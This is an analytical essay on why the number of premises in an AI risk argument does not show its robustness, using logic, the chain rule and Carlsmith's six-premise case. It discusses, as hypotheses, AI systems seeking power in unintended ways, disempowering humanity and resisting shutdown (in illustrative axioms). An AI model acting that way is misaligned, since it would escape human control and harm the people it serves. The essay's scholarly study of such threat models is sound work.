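# Why the number of premises does not show how robust an AI risk argument is

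## AI risk arguments and what people infer from their length

An argument for AI risk is an attempt to show that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a catastrophe about as bad. Philosophers, forecasters and bloggers have published many such arguments, often as a numbered list of claims with the conclusion at the end. One well-known list has six entries and another has two, and people on both sides of the debate treat the length as evidence. Some sceptics hold that a long list of claims about the future will rarely come true in full, while some proponents hold that a short list of reasonable claims ought to worry anybody. Both groups rely on the premise count, which is the number of premises listed separately in one written version of an argument, but the same argument can be written in many versions with different numbers of premises.

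### Premises, validity and conditional probability

Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, treat an argument as a set of propositions made up of a conclusion and one or more reasons meant to justify it. The reasons consist of premises, which are claims the arguer assumes to support the conclusion. Hoffmann and Catrambone mention in passing that a single reason can itself be a set of premises, which makes it awkward to count premises.

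An argument is valid when its form alone guarantees a true conclusion from true premises, but a valid argument can have false premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives an example involving a safety case, the document in which a developer argues that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the developer has good incident monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and a set of emergency protocols, and concludes that it will take the AI offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. The conclusion does not follow, because the shutdown could still take eight days with all three measures in place. To make the argument valid, the developer adds a side-claim that if all three measures are in place, the system goes offline within seven days. The argument is now valid and has one more premise, but the doubt about the shutdown time has only moved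 into that premise.

Conditional probability is the probability of a claim given that certain other claims are true. A flight may have a one-in-five chance of leaving late, and a much higher chance given a snowstorm at the airport. Writers use a vertical bar for "given", so the chance that two claims both hold is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Adding a claim to a list can lower the chance that everything on the list is true but can never raise it, because no probability exceeds 1. Much of the suspicion of long arguments comes from this fact.

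### How informal arguments differ from formal ones

People write AI risk arguments in ordinary English, where one sentence can make three claims and there is no rule for dividing it into premises. Two readers can therefore count different numbers of premises in the same argument. In formal logic, a fixed language defines what counts as a sentence, so everyone who counts the premises of a written proof gets the same number.

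People also leave claims out. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview show. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument had at least one hidden premise, a claim the argument needs but the speaker does not state. Roman Yampolskiy, a prominent pessimist, argued on the show that controlling superintelligent AI permanently would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and he concluded that the problem is unsolvable in the long run. He never said that nobody has yet kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, though his argument depends on it. Speakers on the podcast stated nearly all of their factual claims and forecasts, but left out roughly 40% of their definitions and roughly 40%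 of their value judgements.

Some AI risk arguments are presented without a list of premises. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Anyone who wants to count the book's premises has to write them first. In 1995, Dan Levi drew a radical conclusion from this kind of difficulty. According to Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises*, he held that premises only seem to be missing because analysts insist on setting out every argument as premises and a conclusion. Numbered lists are probably too useful to give up for that reason, but Levi had a point, because the list is partly the analyst's own work.

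Finally, the premises of an informal argument usually support the conclusion without entailing it. In *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the main arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) advise readers to view these arguments "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". A person can accept every premise of such an argument and still reasonably doubt the conclusion, and the number of premises does not show how much doubt is reasonable.

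### Carlsmith's six premises

A much-cited numbered version comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns what he calls APS systems, where the letters stand for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, or business, military and political strategy.
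- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the environment.

An existential catastrophe, in a definition Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would qualify, and so might some futures in which people survive. In plain words, his premises are that by 2070:

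1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. Given premise 1, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Given premises 1–2, it will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, whatever inputs they met in use, than to build APS systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Given premises 1–3, some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and the effects will be large (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total).
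5. Given premises 1–4, some of this power-seeking will grow, taken together, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. Given premises 1–5, this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Because the later premises are stated as "given" the earlier ones, a reader who thinks premise 1 unlikely can still judge premise 5 by supposing that the first four have come true and asking what would happen next. Premises 1 to 5 are forecasts, while premise 6 is largely a value judgement. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that runaway systems impose on people, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power. To accept premise 1, a reader has to believe that three properties can come together in one system, that engineers will learn how to build it, and that somebody will be able to pay for it. Carlsmith counts all this as one premise, but another careful author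 might have split it into three or four. He also gives each premise a probability, and in an appendix he restates the case with three premises.

### Versions with two to six premises

Other authors divide the argument differently. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, uses two premises, one about how powerful AI will become and one about what happens if it becomes that powerful. Grace (2022) sets out three claims in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* before looking for flaws in them. Linch Zhang's *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (2026) and *The Basic Case For Doom*, by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, each have four steps. Alex Flint's 2021 essay "AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists" also has four, according to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026).

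| Version | Listed premises | What the author concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2 | AI will destroy humanity, where "destroy" covers extinction, near-extinction and loss of autonomy |
| Carlsmith's appendix | 3 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI |
| Grace's outline | 3 | The future will very likely be bad if people build superhuman AI |
| Linch | 4 | Most people should be significantly worried |
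| Bentham's Bulldog | 4 | There is a non-trivial chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades |
| Flint | 4 | Prudence calls for precaution |
| Carlsmith's main text | 6 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |

The right-hand column shows that these authors are not all arguing for the same thing, so a difference in length in the middle column may reflect a more ambitious conclusion, or just a different one. Equal length can also mislead. Flint's four premises are that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have historically been dangerous, that uncoordinated deployment for profit adds to the risk, and that prudence demands precaution. Nothing in that summary concerns an AI's goals, which are central to the four steps in Bentham's Bulldog's argument.

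The number of premises can also depend on who counts them. Grace lists eight supporting reasons under her three claims, so a reader could count three premises or eleven. For her last claim, she offers two routes to disaster, one rapid and one gradual, and says that at least one of them holds. If a critic ruled out the rapid route, the gradual one would remain, so it would be odd to count them as two more premises that must both be true.

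The typical argument in conversation falls within the published range. Koçak and colleagues found that chains of reasoning on the podcast usually had four to seven premises, with a median of five and a maximum of fifteen, including hidden premises that the language models filled in. Pessimistic conclusions had slightly more premises on average than optimistic ones (5.85 versus 5.47). The researchers suggest that pessimists on this show may have felt obliged to argue at greater length. If so, the extra premises reflect the audience at least as much as they reflect AI.

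### Two opposite inferences

Birnbaum (2024), in *Against AI As An Existential Risk*, gathered the best sceptical arguments he could find and titled one section "Long-winded arguments tend to fail". Logan Zoellner gives two reasons in *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*: a long argument depends on more details being right than a short one does, and it gives its author more opportunities to slip up. He thinks a chain of several "therefores" rarely avoids these problems outside pure mathematics, and he asks for arguments that fit into a sentence or two. He also requires each claim to be self-evident or supported by evidence, and he dismisses as weak even the very short argument that AI will be powerful, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things, and that AI could therefore doom everyone.

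Hanania's *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* makes a similar argument by counting objections instead of premises. He says the pessimists are wrong if sceptics are right about just one objection. With ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The arithmetic is right if the objections are independent and any one of them would be fatal. Hanania partly acknowledges the difficulty, noting that two of his own eight objections are close to each other, that another may be a special case of the one next to it, and that "you can divide the arguments however you want".

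Proponents, by contrast, treat a short version of the argument as a strong one. Bentham's Bulldog recommends the case for doom because "it requires just a few steps and none of them are obviously wrong". He asks readers to set aside the conclusion and check whether any step seems ridiculous. Linch likewise asks whether any of his points seem implausible, and ends by saying that "None of the individual premises here are exotic". Neither claims certainty. Bentham's Bulldog would bet on humanity surviving, but wants readers to believe the danger is real enough to act on. Still, the small number of steps makes their arguments more persuasive, because it suggests that there are few places to go wrong.

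The two inferences are suspicious because one person can draw both. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms quotes the same blogger defending a more optimistic view than Harms's own, arguing that it is reasonable to doubt the story of doom because it needs several "controversial steps". The blogger's two positions are compatible, since a danger can be improbable and still worth acting on. But he counts few steps when he wants readers to take the danger seriously and many when he wants to calm them, and the count doesn't establish whether the danger is worth acting on or how likely it is.

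### Robustness

Both sides want to know how robust the case for AI risk is. Robustness is how well a conclusion remains supported if some of the claims behind it prove false or doubtful.

How robust an AI risk argument is depends heavily on how its premises fit together. In an example from *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues* (2015), a prosecutor has several reasons for thinking a defendant guilty. If each reason separately lends some support, refuting one only weakens the case. The prosecutor could instead adopt a simplifying assumption that makes the case depend on every reason at once. This makes the case tidier to argue, since she can take the reasons one at a time, but the defence can now win by refuting the weakest. The case is much less robust, even though the number of reasons is the same. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes the testing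 theorist Michael Kane as saying that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link. The paper replies that this maxim presupposes that the inferences form a chain, and that whether they do is "a prior question".

Robustness is easy to confuse with truth, validity and persuasiveness. People can reach a true conclusion through an argument that a single contrary fact would defeat. If AI did cause a catastrophe, that would not make every past argument predicting it a good one. The developer with the seven-day shutdown made the argument valid by adding a side-claim, but this did not make the shutdown any more certain. In a comment under *The simplest case for AI catastrophe*, Linch explained that he had deliberately dropped many of his usual signs of uncertainty because he thought the essay would be more pleasant to read without them. That may well have persuaded some readers, but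 it did not change the evidence for his premises.

A reader of Zoellner's post pointed out that "a conjunctive argument doesn't become likelier because you don't state some of the premises." Two experts who share a background can leave most of an argument unsaid, while a newcomer needs all of it, plus explanations that the rest of the argument doesn't depend on. The same reader thought the count still matters for an ideal version of the argument, which states every necessary premise and nothing superfluous. This is the best defence of counting, but it works only if there is a way to tell which version is ideal. The philosopher Goddu (2011), in *How Many Premises Can an Argument Have?*, argues that an argument could have infinitely many premises, and that there is a plausible case for arguments with none.

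### The rewriting test

Someone might measure an argument's robustness by counting its premises, multiplying probabilities, or counting the claims whose failure would be fatal. We can test any such measure by merging several premises into one, or splitting one into several, without changing what the argument assumes overall. This rewriting cannot change the argument's robustness, because the claims and the support they give to the conclusion stay the same. If the verdict changes anyway, the measure depends on the wording.

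The instructions to raters in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) are the nearest published parallel to the rewriting test. Raters score critiques of a position on strength and centrality, and the product of the two scores is meant to capture how far a critique refutes the position. Extra material, even if mistaken, should not usually lower that product, so a critique with 90% wrong arguments and one correct one should generally get the same product as the correct argument alone. These instructions deal with added content, while the rewriting test rearranges the same content, but they have a similar aim, which is for raters to judge what an argument achieves regardless of how much text surrounds it.

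Passing the test is a minimum requirement. A measure that gave every argument in the world the same score would pass it too.

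## How to rewrite an argument with more or fewer premises

An author can change the number of premises in an argument in at least five ways, none of which requires new evidence about AI.

### Joining and splitting

The simplest way to reduce the number of premises is to join them with "and". Premises A, B and C can become the single premise "A and B and C", which is true exactly when all three are true. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with the common complaint that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms AI causes today. Its version has two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: hype and investment increase, technology executives dominate policy discussions while lobbying for self-regulation, companies frame public debate around future risks, and politicians legislate for possible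 future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. Making each effect a separate premise would give the argument five premises. Swoboda and colleagues evaluate the effects one at a time, and they ask three questions about the first: whether investment has risen, whether talk of existential risk caused the rise, and whether extra investment would distract anyone from current harms.

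Splitting goes the other way, and the original sentence doesn't need to contain an "and". For any claims p and q,

p is equivalent to (p or q) and (p or not q).

Suppose p is "engineers will build APS systems by 2070" (Carlsmith's term for AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness) and q is "it will rain in London on 1 January 2070". If it rains, "p or no rain" is true only if p is true, and if it stays dry, the same holds for "p or rain". So the two new premises are both true exactly when p is true. Roche and Sober give a general version in *Explanation = unification?*, with any number of mutually exclusive alternatives in place of q and not q. London will have between 0 and 365 rainy days in 2070, so one premise about AI can become 366 premises of the form "engineers will build APS systems by 2070, or London will have exactly n rainy days that year".

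A related split is very common in real arguments. If a forecast implies a milestone, the forecast is equivalent to two claims, that the milestone will happen and that if it does, the forecast will come true. (This equivalence requires the logician's "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first half is false. In ordinary English, "if" usually means more than this.) For example, the forecast that AI will become extremely powerful and destroy humanity splits into "AI will become extremely powerful" and "if it does, it will destroy humanity", which is roughly the two-premise argument of Cappelen and colleagues. Adding more milestones in between gives something like Carlsmith's six premises. Each piece is at least as probable as the original forecast, which matters when people multiply the probabilities of the pieces.

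### Moving a premise into the conclusion

The deduction theorem, a standard result in logic, lets an author turn a premise into a condition. If C follows from some premises together with A, then "if A, then C" follows from the other premises alone. The author can repeat this until there are no premises left. Start with the two-premise argument:

1. AI will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity.

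An argument might have two premises, (1) that AI will become extremely powerful and (2) that if AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity. Together they entail that AI will destroy humanity. If we move premise 1 into the conclusion, the conclusion becomes "if AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity", which just repeats premise 2, the only premise left. If we move premise 2 as well, the conclusion becomes "if powerful AI would destroy humanity, then if AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity". This needs no premises, but it contains no information about AI.

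Shortening the list this way weakens the conclusion. Sometimes an author wants the weaker conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, and they can defend it without forecasting that anyone will build the AI in question.

According to *OSSA Day Two*, a report on The Non Sequitur blog of a talk by Goddu, he thinks that some conceptions of an argument allow for zero premises and others don't. One person in the audience suggested proofs of logical truths as examples. Another wondered whether the question misrepresents arguments, which are supposed to be transitions in thought. Goddu was firmer that an argument can have infinitely many premises, whether arguments are sets of propositions, sentences or speech acts. His example is an argument that the numbers can be paired with the even numbers: 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on. A mathematician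 can also state the pairing in one line, by matching each number with its double.

### Writing down the rule of inference

A list can also grow without limit because someone keeps asking why the conclusion follows. The classic case is Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue of 1895. Achilles has two premises taken from Euclid:

- (A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to each other.
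- (B) Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.

He concludes (Z) that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z follows from them. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept (C), "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and writes it in his notebook. The Tortoise now accepts A, B and C, but points out that "if A, B and C are true, Z must be true" is a further claim, so Achilles writes that down as D. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook is nearly full, and the Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

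Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to Carroll's piece in his lifetime, although it is now a classic in the philosophy of logic. *Carroll's Paradox*, on the mathematics website Platonic Realms, draws the usual lesson that a system of logic needs rules of inference as well as axioms. Achilles still has to infer something from his premises, however many he collects.

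The same thing could happen to an AI risk argument. After the second premise of the distraction argument, a stubborn reader could demand a third, "if premises 1 and 2 are true, then the talk distracts from present harms", then a fourth, and so on. The third premise would add no assumption, because the first two already entail the conclusion. The second premise does add one. Swoboda and colleagues object that extra investment could fund work on both future risks and current harms, so a person could accept all four effects and still deny that any distraction follows. A linking premise of the form "if all this is true, the conclusion is true" therefore adds an assumption only if the argument had a gap without it, but it looks the same on a numbered list either way.

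### Stating or suppressing background claims

Authors also choose which premises to state. In a reconstruction by Koçak and colleagues, the investor Marc Andreessen argues that fears of AI destroying humanity are unfounded speculation, and one of his stated premises is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. He does not state that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary, though his argument depends on it. Adding this premise makes his list longer and may help his opponents, who can then ask what makes a forecast extraordinary.

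An enthymeme is traditionally defined as an argument with a missing premise, but Goddu treats it as an incomplete expression of a complete argument. On Goddu's view, stating the hidden premise changes only the wording, not the argument. That view fits the Andreessen case well, though analysts still have to work out which argument a speaker was expressing.

Some background claims follow from a stated premise. Carlsmith's list does not mention that industrial civilisation will last long enough for anybody to build an APS system, but his first premise, that such systems will become possible and affordable by 2070, implies it. He could have added this claim as a seventh premise without assuming anything more.

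### The search for a natural unit

If claims had smallest parts, people could count those parts instead of sentences. Philosophers of science have looked for such parts, mostly for other reasons.

Friedman (1974) proposed in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* that science explains things by reducing the number of independent facts people have to accept as given. The kinetic theory of gases, for example, replaces three separate facts about how gases behave with one, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Salmon (1990) pointed out that this account works only if we can count assumptions. Friedman admitted that it was unclear "what counts as one law and what counts as two", since any law is equivalent to a set of as many laws as one likes.

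He suggested counting only claims that are acceptable independently. Roughly, one claim is acceptable independently of another if some grounds are sufficient for accepting the first but not the second. A claim is a single unit if nobody can divide it into two claims that are each acceptable independently of the whole. This rule handles the example of rain in London. A confident forecast of rain would be enough reason to accept "APS systems or rain", but then the only reason left to accept "APS systems or no rain" is that engineers will build APS systems. So the pair counts as one unit. Under the same rule, four laws that each have their own evidence remain four units after someone joins them with "and".

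Philip Kitcher published an objection in 1976 that many philosophers regard as devastating. Friedman's theory implies that only single units can explain anything. Kitcher's counterexample, as Roche and Sober present it, combines the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, with the first law of thermodynamics. Each law has its own evidence, so they count as two units, yet together they explain how an ideal gas expands when no heat flows in or out. Roche and Sober agree that this refutes Friedman's definition, but they repair it with a stricter notion of entailment that allows no unneeded content in the premises.

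Kitcher's objection is about explanation, so someone who only wanted to count premises could accept it. Salmon raised a more damaging worry, which is that "all F are G" divides into "all F that are H are G" and "all F that are not H are G". For example, "every APS system will seek power" divides into one claim about systems trained mainly on text and another about all other systems. Friedman replied in a letter that people usually accept the two halves only because they follow from the whole. That may be so, but then the number of premises depends on a person's grounds for the claim. Someone who believes the general claim on theoretical grounds has one premise, while someone who tested the two kinds of system separately has two, even if they both write the same sentence. Roche and Sober consider including any possible evidence, whether or not anybody has it. Every law can then be divided,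 which leaves no single units to count.

Friedman also starts from laws that the scientific community accepts. Roche and Sober interpret acceptance as a probability above some threshold of at least one half. Many people who take AI risk seriously give some premises of the argument a probability below one half, so they can't apply Friedman's method to it.

### Content parts

Another line of work restricts which consequences of a theory count as parts of it. Gemes, in *Content & Watkins' Account of Natural Axiomatizations*, begins with five rules that John Watkins proposed in 1984 for writing out a theory's basic claims, or axioms, in a natural way. One rule says to prefer a longer list to an equivalent shorter one, provided the longer list breaks none of the other rules. That prevents joining, but it seems to reward splitting, and Graham Oddie found a split that the other rules allowed. Here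 is his example with AI terms filled in. The theory has two axioms:

- Every planning system seeks power.
- Every system that seeks power resists shutdown.

Oddie's version has four:

- Every planning system that resists shutdown seeks power.
- Every planning system that accepts shutdown seeks power.
- No planning system that accepts shutdown seeks power.
- No other system that accepts shutdown seeks power.

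Together, the second and third axioms mean that no planning system accepts shutdown, so they are consistent even though they look contradictory. Each of the four axioms rules out one combination of planning, power-seeking and response to shutdown, and the two original axioms together rule out the same four combinations. By Watkins's rules, the four-axiom version is the natural one.

Gemes blocks this with a definition. A claim is part of a theory's content if it follows from the theory and the theory has no stronger consequence that uses only the claim's vocabulary. This excludes "every planning system that resists shutdown seeks power" when the theory also implies "every planning system seeks power", which is stronger and uses only words from the first claim. "APS systems or rain" is excluded for the same reason. The definition also explains why some premises that look divisible are not.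 "There will be a system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness" does not split into one claim for each property, because three different systems could make those claims true.

The philosophers Gerhard Schurz and Paul Weingartner developed a similar idea for measuring how close a false theory comes to the truth. They break a theory into its relevant elements, which are claims that contain no padding such as "or rain" and cannot be split into shorter ones. Cevolani and Festa (2020), in *A partial consequence account of truthlikeness*, call this a "conjunctive" picture of a proposition, in contrast to the more usual picture of it as a set of possible worlds.

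Epistemologists who study coherence, meaning how well a set of beliefs hangs together, face the same problem. Moretti and Akiba, in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence and the Problem of Belief Individuation*, show that several measures of coherence change when someone rewrites the beliefs. One measure, due to Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the beliefs are true by the product of their separate probabilities, and a score above 1 means that the beliefs cohere. If A and B are unrelated beliefs, each with probability one half, their score is ¼ ÷ (½ × ½) = 1, which is neutral. If the same information is written as "A and B" together with "A", the score is ¼ ÷ (¼ × ½) = 2, so rewriting alone has made the beliefs coherent by this measure. *Genuine Coherence as Mutual Confirmation Between Content Elements* (2017) proposes solving this problem by calculating coherence over content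 elements.

Philosophers can define units, and their definitions exclude the silliest splits. But the definitions need a formal language with a fixed list of basic terms, and *Zwart and Franssen's impossibility theorem* (Schurz and Weingartner 2010) ends with a discussion of how its results depend on the choice of language. For example, "The system that the army buys in 2040 will be an APS system" is one content part if "APS system" is a basic term, but three if the basic terms are capability, planning and awareness. English has no official list of basic terms, and writers in this debate constantly coin new ones.

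Gemes's definition also has a different purpose. It identifies what a set of claims contains, while an argument has to lead a reader from some claims to others. In the two-premise argument, with "if" in the logician's sense, "If AI becomes extremely powerful, it will destroy humanity" is not a content part, because the premises also entail "AI will destroy humanity", which is stronger and uses only words from the conditional. The natural list is therefore "AI will become extremely powerful" and "AI will destroy humanity". This list is a fine summary of what a pessimist believes, but it is useless as an argument because the conclusion is now one of the premises.

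### How *Why They Disagree* arrives at a number

Koçak and colleagues had to divide ordinary speech into premises for their study of the Lex Fridman podcast. They sort premises into five types: facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. They use three operators to show that premises work together, that one claim leads to another, or that a value judgement is about a claim. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, first summarise what a guest said about AI and then independently extract the conclusions and premises. The models add unstated premises on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. With a second prompt, each model checks its own work, including for missing premises. GPT-4.1 then compares the two results and picks one or combines them.

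The count depends largely on these choices. Every premise has a type, so a remark like "chatbots are getting more persuasive, which damages elections, and that's terrible" becomes three premises: a fact, a causal claim and a value judgement. But the definitions of the types don't limit how much a premise of one type can contain. Yampolskiy forecasts that AI systems will keep improving, learning, eventually modifying themselves, and interacting with the environment and with malevolent actors. The study counts this whole forecast as one premise.

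The count also depends on where one argument ends and another begins. AI researcher Yann LeCun's case against catastrophic risk has 15 premises, as many as any chain in the study by Koçak and colleagues, while the Yampolskiy argument they compare it with has eight. But LeCun's premises form three parallel routes to the conclusion, so another analyst could have counted three shorter arguments. One route has only four premises, about AI assistants that filter out manipulation and how countermeasures tend to follow new technologies. Logic textbooks don't settle how to count arguments. *A Few Remarks On The Individuation Of Arguments* (1998) notes that Irving Copi and Monroe Beardsley define an argument in much the same way but count arguments quite differently.

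Koçak and colleagues report that they rewrote the prompts over many rounds, and they warn that other researchers would have to do the same for other models or debates. Two doctoral students checked the output for thirty summaries. In November 2025 the software had extracted 109 chains from them, and the students had reservations about 11. By June 2026 a revised version was extracting 200 chains from the same summaries, and both students accepted 196 without reservation. One student noticed that the software sometimes treated a point the student had recorded as a separate conclusion as a premise for another conclusion. For instance, the student recorded the computer scientist Andrew Ng as concluding that AI will drive inequality, while the software made this a premise for his view that debates about controlling advanced AI are a distraction. The student called this a reasonable difference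 that also arises between human readers.

This does not undermine comparisons among the study's guests, because the study applied the same procedure to all of them. But its median of five premises and Carlsmith's six are not on the same scale.

### Assuming less

People who prefer short arguments often want an argument that assumes less, which is sensible. But a list of premises can get shorter without assuming less. One can check by comparing the full sets of premises, including hidden ones. Set A assumes less than set B if B entails every premise in A, but A does not entail every premise in B. If each set entails the other, they assume the same things. (Moretti and Akiba define equivalent sets of beliefs this way.) If A assumes less than B, A is at least as probable as B, however many premises each contains.

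Consider an argument that AI endangers humanity with three premises:

1. AI systems will become conscious.
2. AI systems will be better than people at planning.
3. Some of these systems will have goals that conflict with human survival.

Its author could merge the first two premises into "AI systems will become conscious and will be better than people at planning". A critic who shows that machines cannot be conscious would still refute the merged premise. Or the author could notice that the danger doesn't depend on consciousness and delete premise 1, and then the critic's point would not affect the argument. Both changes leave two premises, but only the deletion produces a different and better argument.

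An argument with more premises can even assume less. The single premise "every APS system will seek power" assumes more than the two premises "every APS system built in the United States will seek power" and "every APS system built in China will seek power", because it also covers systems built elsewhere.

Often, neither of two arguments assumes less than the other. Flint's four premises don't entail the four in Bentham's Bulldog's argument, nor do those four entail Flint's, so the definition doesn't rank the two arguments. Even when the definition does rank two arguments, readers have to settle what the key terms mean before they can tell which premises entail which.

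A premise can also be more or less needed when the premises support a conclusion without entailing it. LeCun could drop one of his three routes and still have an argument. It would assume less, and critics would have fewer claims to attack, but he would have no third route to support his conclusion if the other two failed.

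## What rewriting does to the probability

A reader who merges or splits the premises of an AI risk argument also has to change their probabilities. If the new probabilities are consistent with the old ones, the chance that every premise is true stays the same.

### The chain rule

The formula for two claims, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A), extends to longer lists. To add a third claim, treat "A and B" as one claim and apply the formula again:

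P(A and B and C) = P(A and B) × P(C | A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The same step works for a fourth premise, a fifth and so on. The probability that all the premises are true is therefore the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later one given all the earlier ones. This is the chain rule, and a probability calculated with it is a chain estimate.

In the formula above, the middle expression treats A and B as one premise and the last expression treats them as two. The two expressions are equal, so merging A and B does not change the probability for anyone whose estimates are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Coherent estimates also give logically equivalent claims the same probability, so the result covers splits that do not use "and", such as replacing p with the two premises "p or q" and "p or not q".

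The probabilities of the individual premises do have to change. Suppose a reader gives 65% to the claim that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and then splits that claim in two. If she gives 80% to "possible", she has to give about 81% to "affordable, given that they are possible", because 0.65 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.81. If she gives 65% to each half, the original claim drops to 42%, and she has either changed her mind about AI or made a mistake.

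### Rain, house by house

Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain tomorrow on a street of a hundred houses. We can divide "it will rain on the street" into a hundred premises, one for each house. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁻⁵³, so rain looks practically impossible. Dividing "it will stay dry on the street" in the same way gives 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, but rain and dry weather can't both be practically impossible.

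It is a mistake to treat the houses as unrelated, because once it is raining on the first 99, it is almost certainly raining on the hundredth. Suppose the first house has a 30% chance of rain, and each later house has a 99.99% chance given rain on all the houses before it. By the chain rule, the chance of rain on all 100 houses is 0.3 × 0.9999⁹⁹, or 29.7%. The other 0.3 percentage points are the chance that it rains on the first house but not on all the others.

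Ignoring the connections between premises can also make the product too high. Take a claim p with probability 0.4 and an unrelated claim q with probability 0.5, and split p into "p or q" and "p or not q". The first half has probability

P(p or q) = 0.4 + 0.5 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.7,

and the second half also comes to 0.7. Both halves are true exactly when p is true, which has probability 0.4, so the probability of the second half given the first is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.571. The chain rule then returns the original figure, 0.7 × 0.571 = 0.4. Somebody who multiplies 0.7 by 0.7 gets 0.49, which is too high because the truth of one half makes the other half less likely.

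With more pieces, the same mistake gives a figure that is too low. Suppose q has three mutually exclusive alternatives, each with probability one third. Each of the three new premises then has probability 0.6, and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 is 0.216. With the 366 premises about the number of rainy days in London, the product has more than 140 zeros after the decimal point. But 364 of those premises make no difference to the correct calculation. London cannot have both exactly 10 and exactly 11 rainy days in a year, so if "p or 10 rainy days" and "p or 11 rainy days" are both true, p is true. Every other premise then follows from p, so its conditional probability is 1.

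### Carlsmith's two chain estimates

Carlsmith gives his six premises the probabilities in the middle column below, and the right-hand column multiplies them step by step.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
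| 3. Much harder to build safe ones than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some seek power, with high-impact results | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.14% |

The fourth premise, that power-seeking AI will do more than a trillion dollars of damage, shows how much conditioning matters. Carlsmith gives it 65%, and explains that the probability rises a lot once he supposes that premises 2 and 3 are true, because people are then probably building systems that are unsafe but tempting to use. Without conditioning, his figures would put premise 4 at about 13.5%, assuming it can be true only if the first three are. If each of the six premises likewise requires all the earlier ones, the right-hand column gives their unconditional probabilities. Multiplying those would give about one in 38,000,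 but the correct answer is about one in 19.

In an appendix, Carlsmith restates the argument with three premises. The first, at 65%, is unchanged. The second, at 35%, is that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. The third, at 20%, is that deployed unsafe systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 4.55%.

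The shorter version merges premises 4 to 6 and drops the premise about incentives, so it assumes less. Its probability should therefore be at least 5.14%, but it is slightly lower.

Carlsmith's 35% reflects a coherent view. He explains in a footnote that it is lower than the 40% in the longer version because it no longer assumes strong incentives, and without them an unsafe system is less likely to look attractive to deploy. His figures give an 80% chance of strong incentives, and the premise a 40% chance if they exist. The overall figure comes to 35% if the premise has a 15% chance without them, since (0.80 × 0.40) + (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.35.

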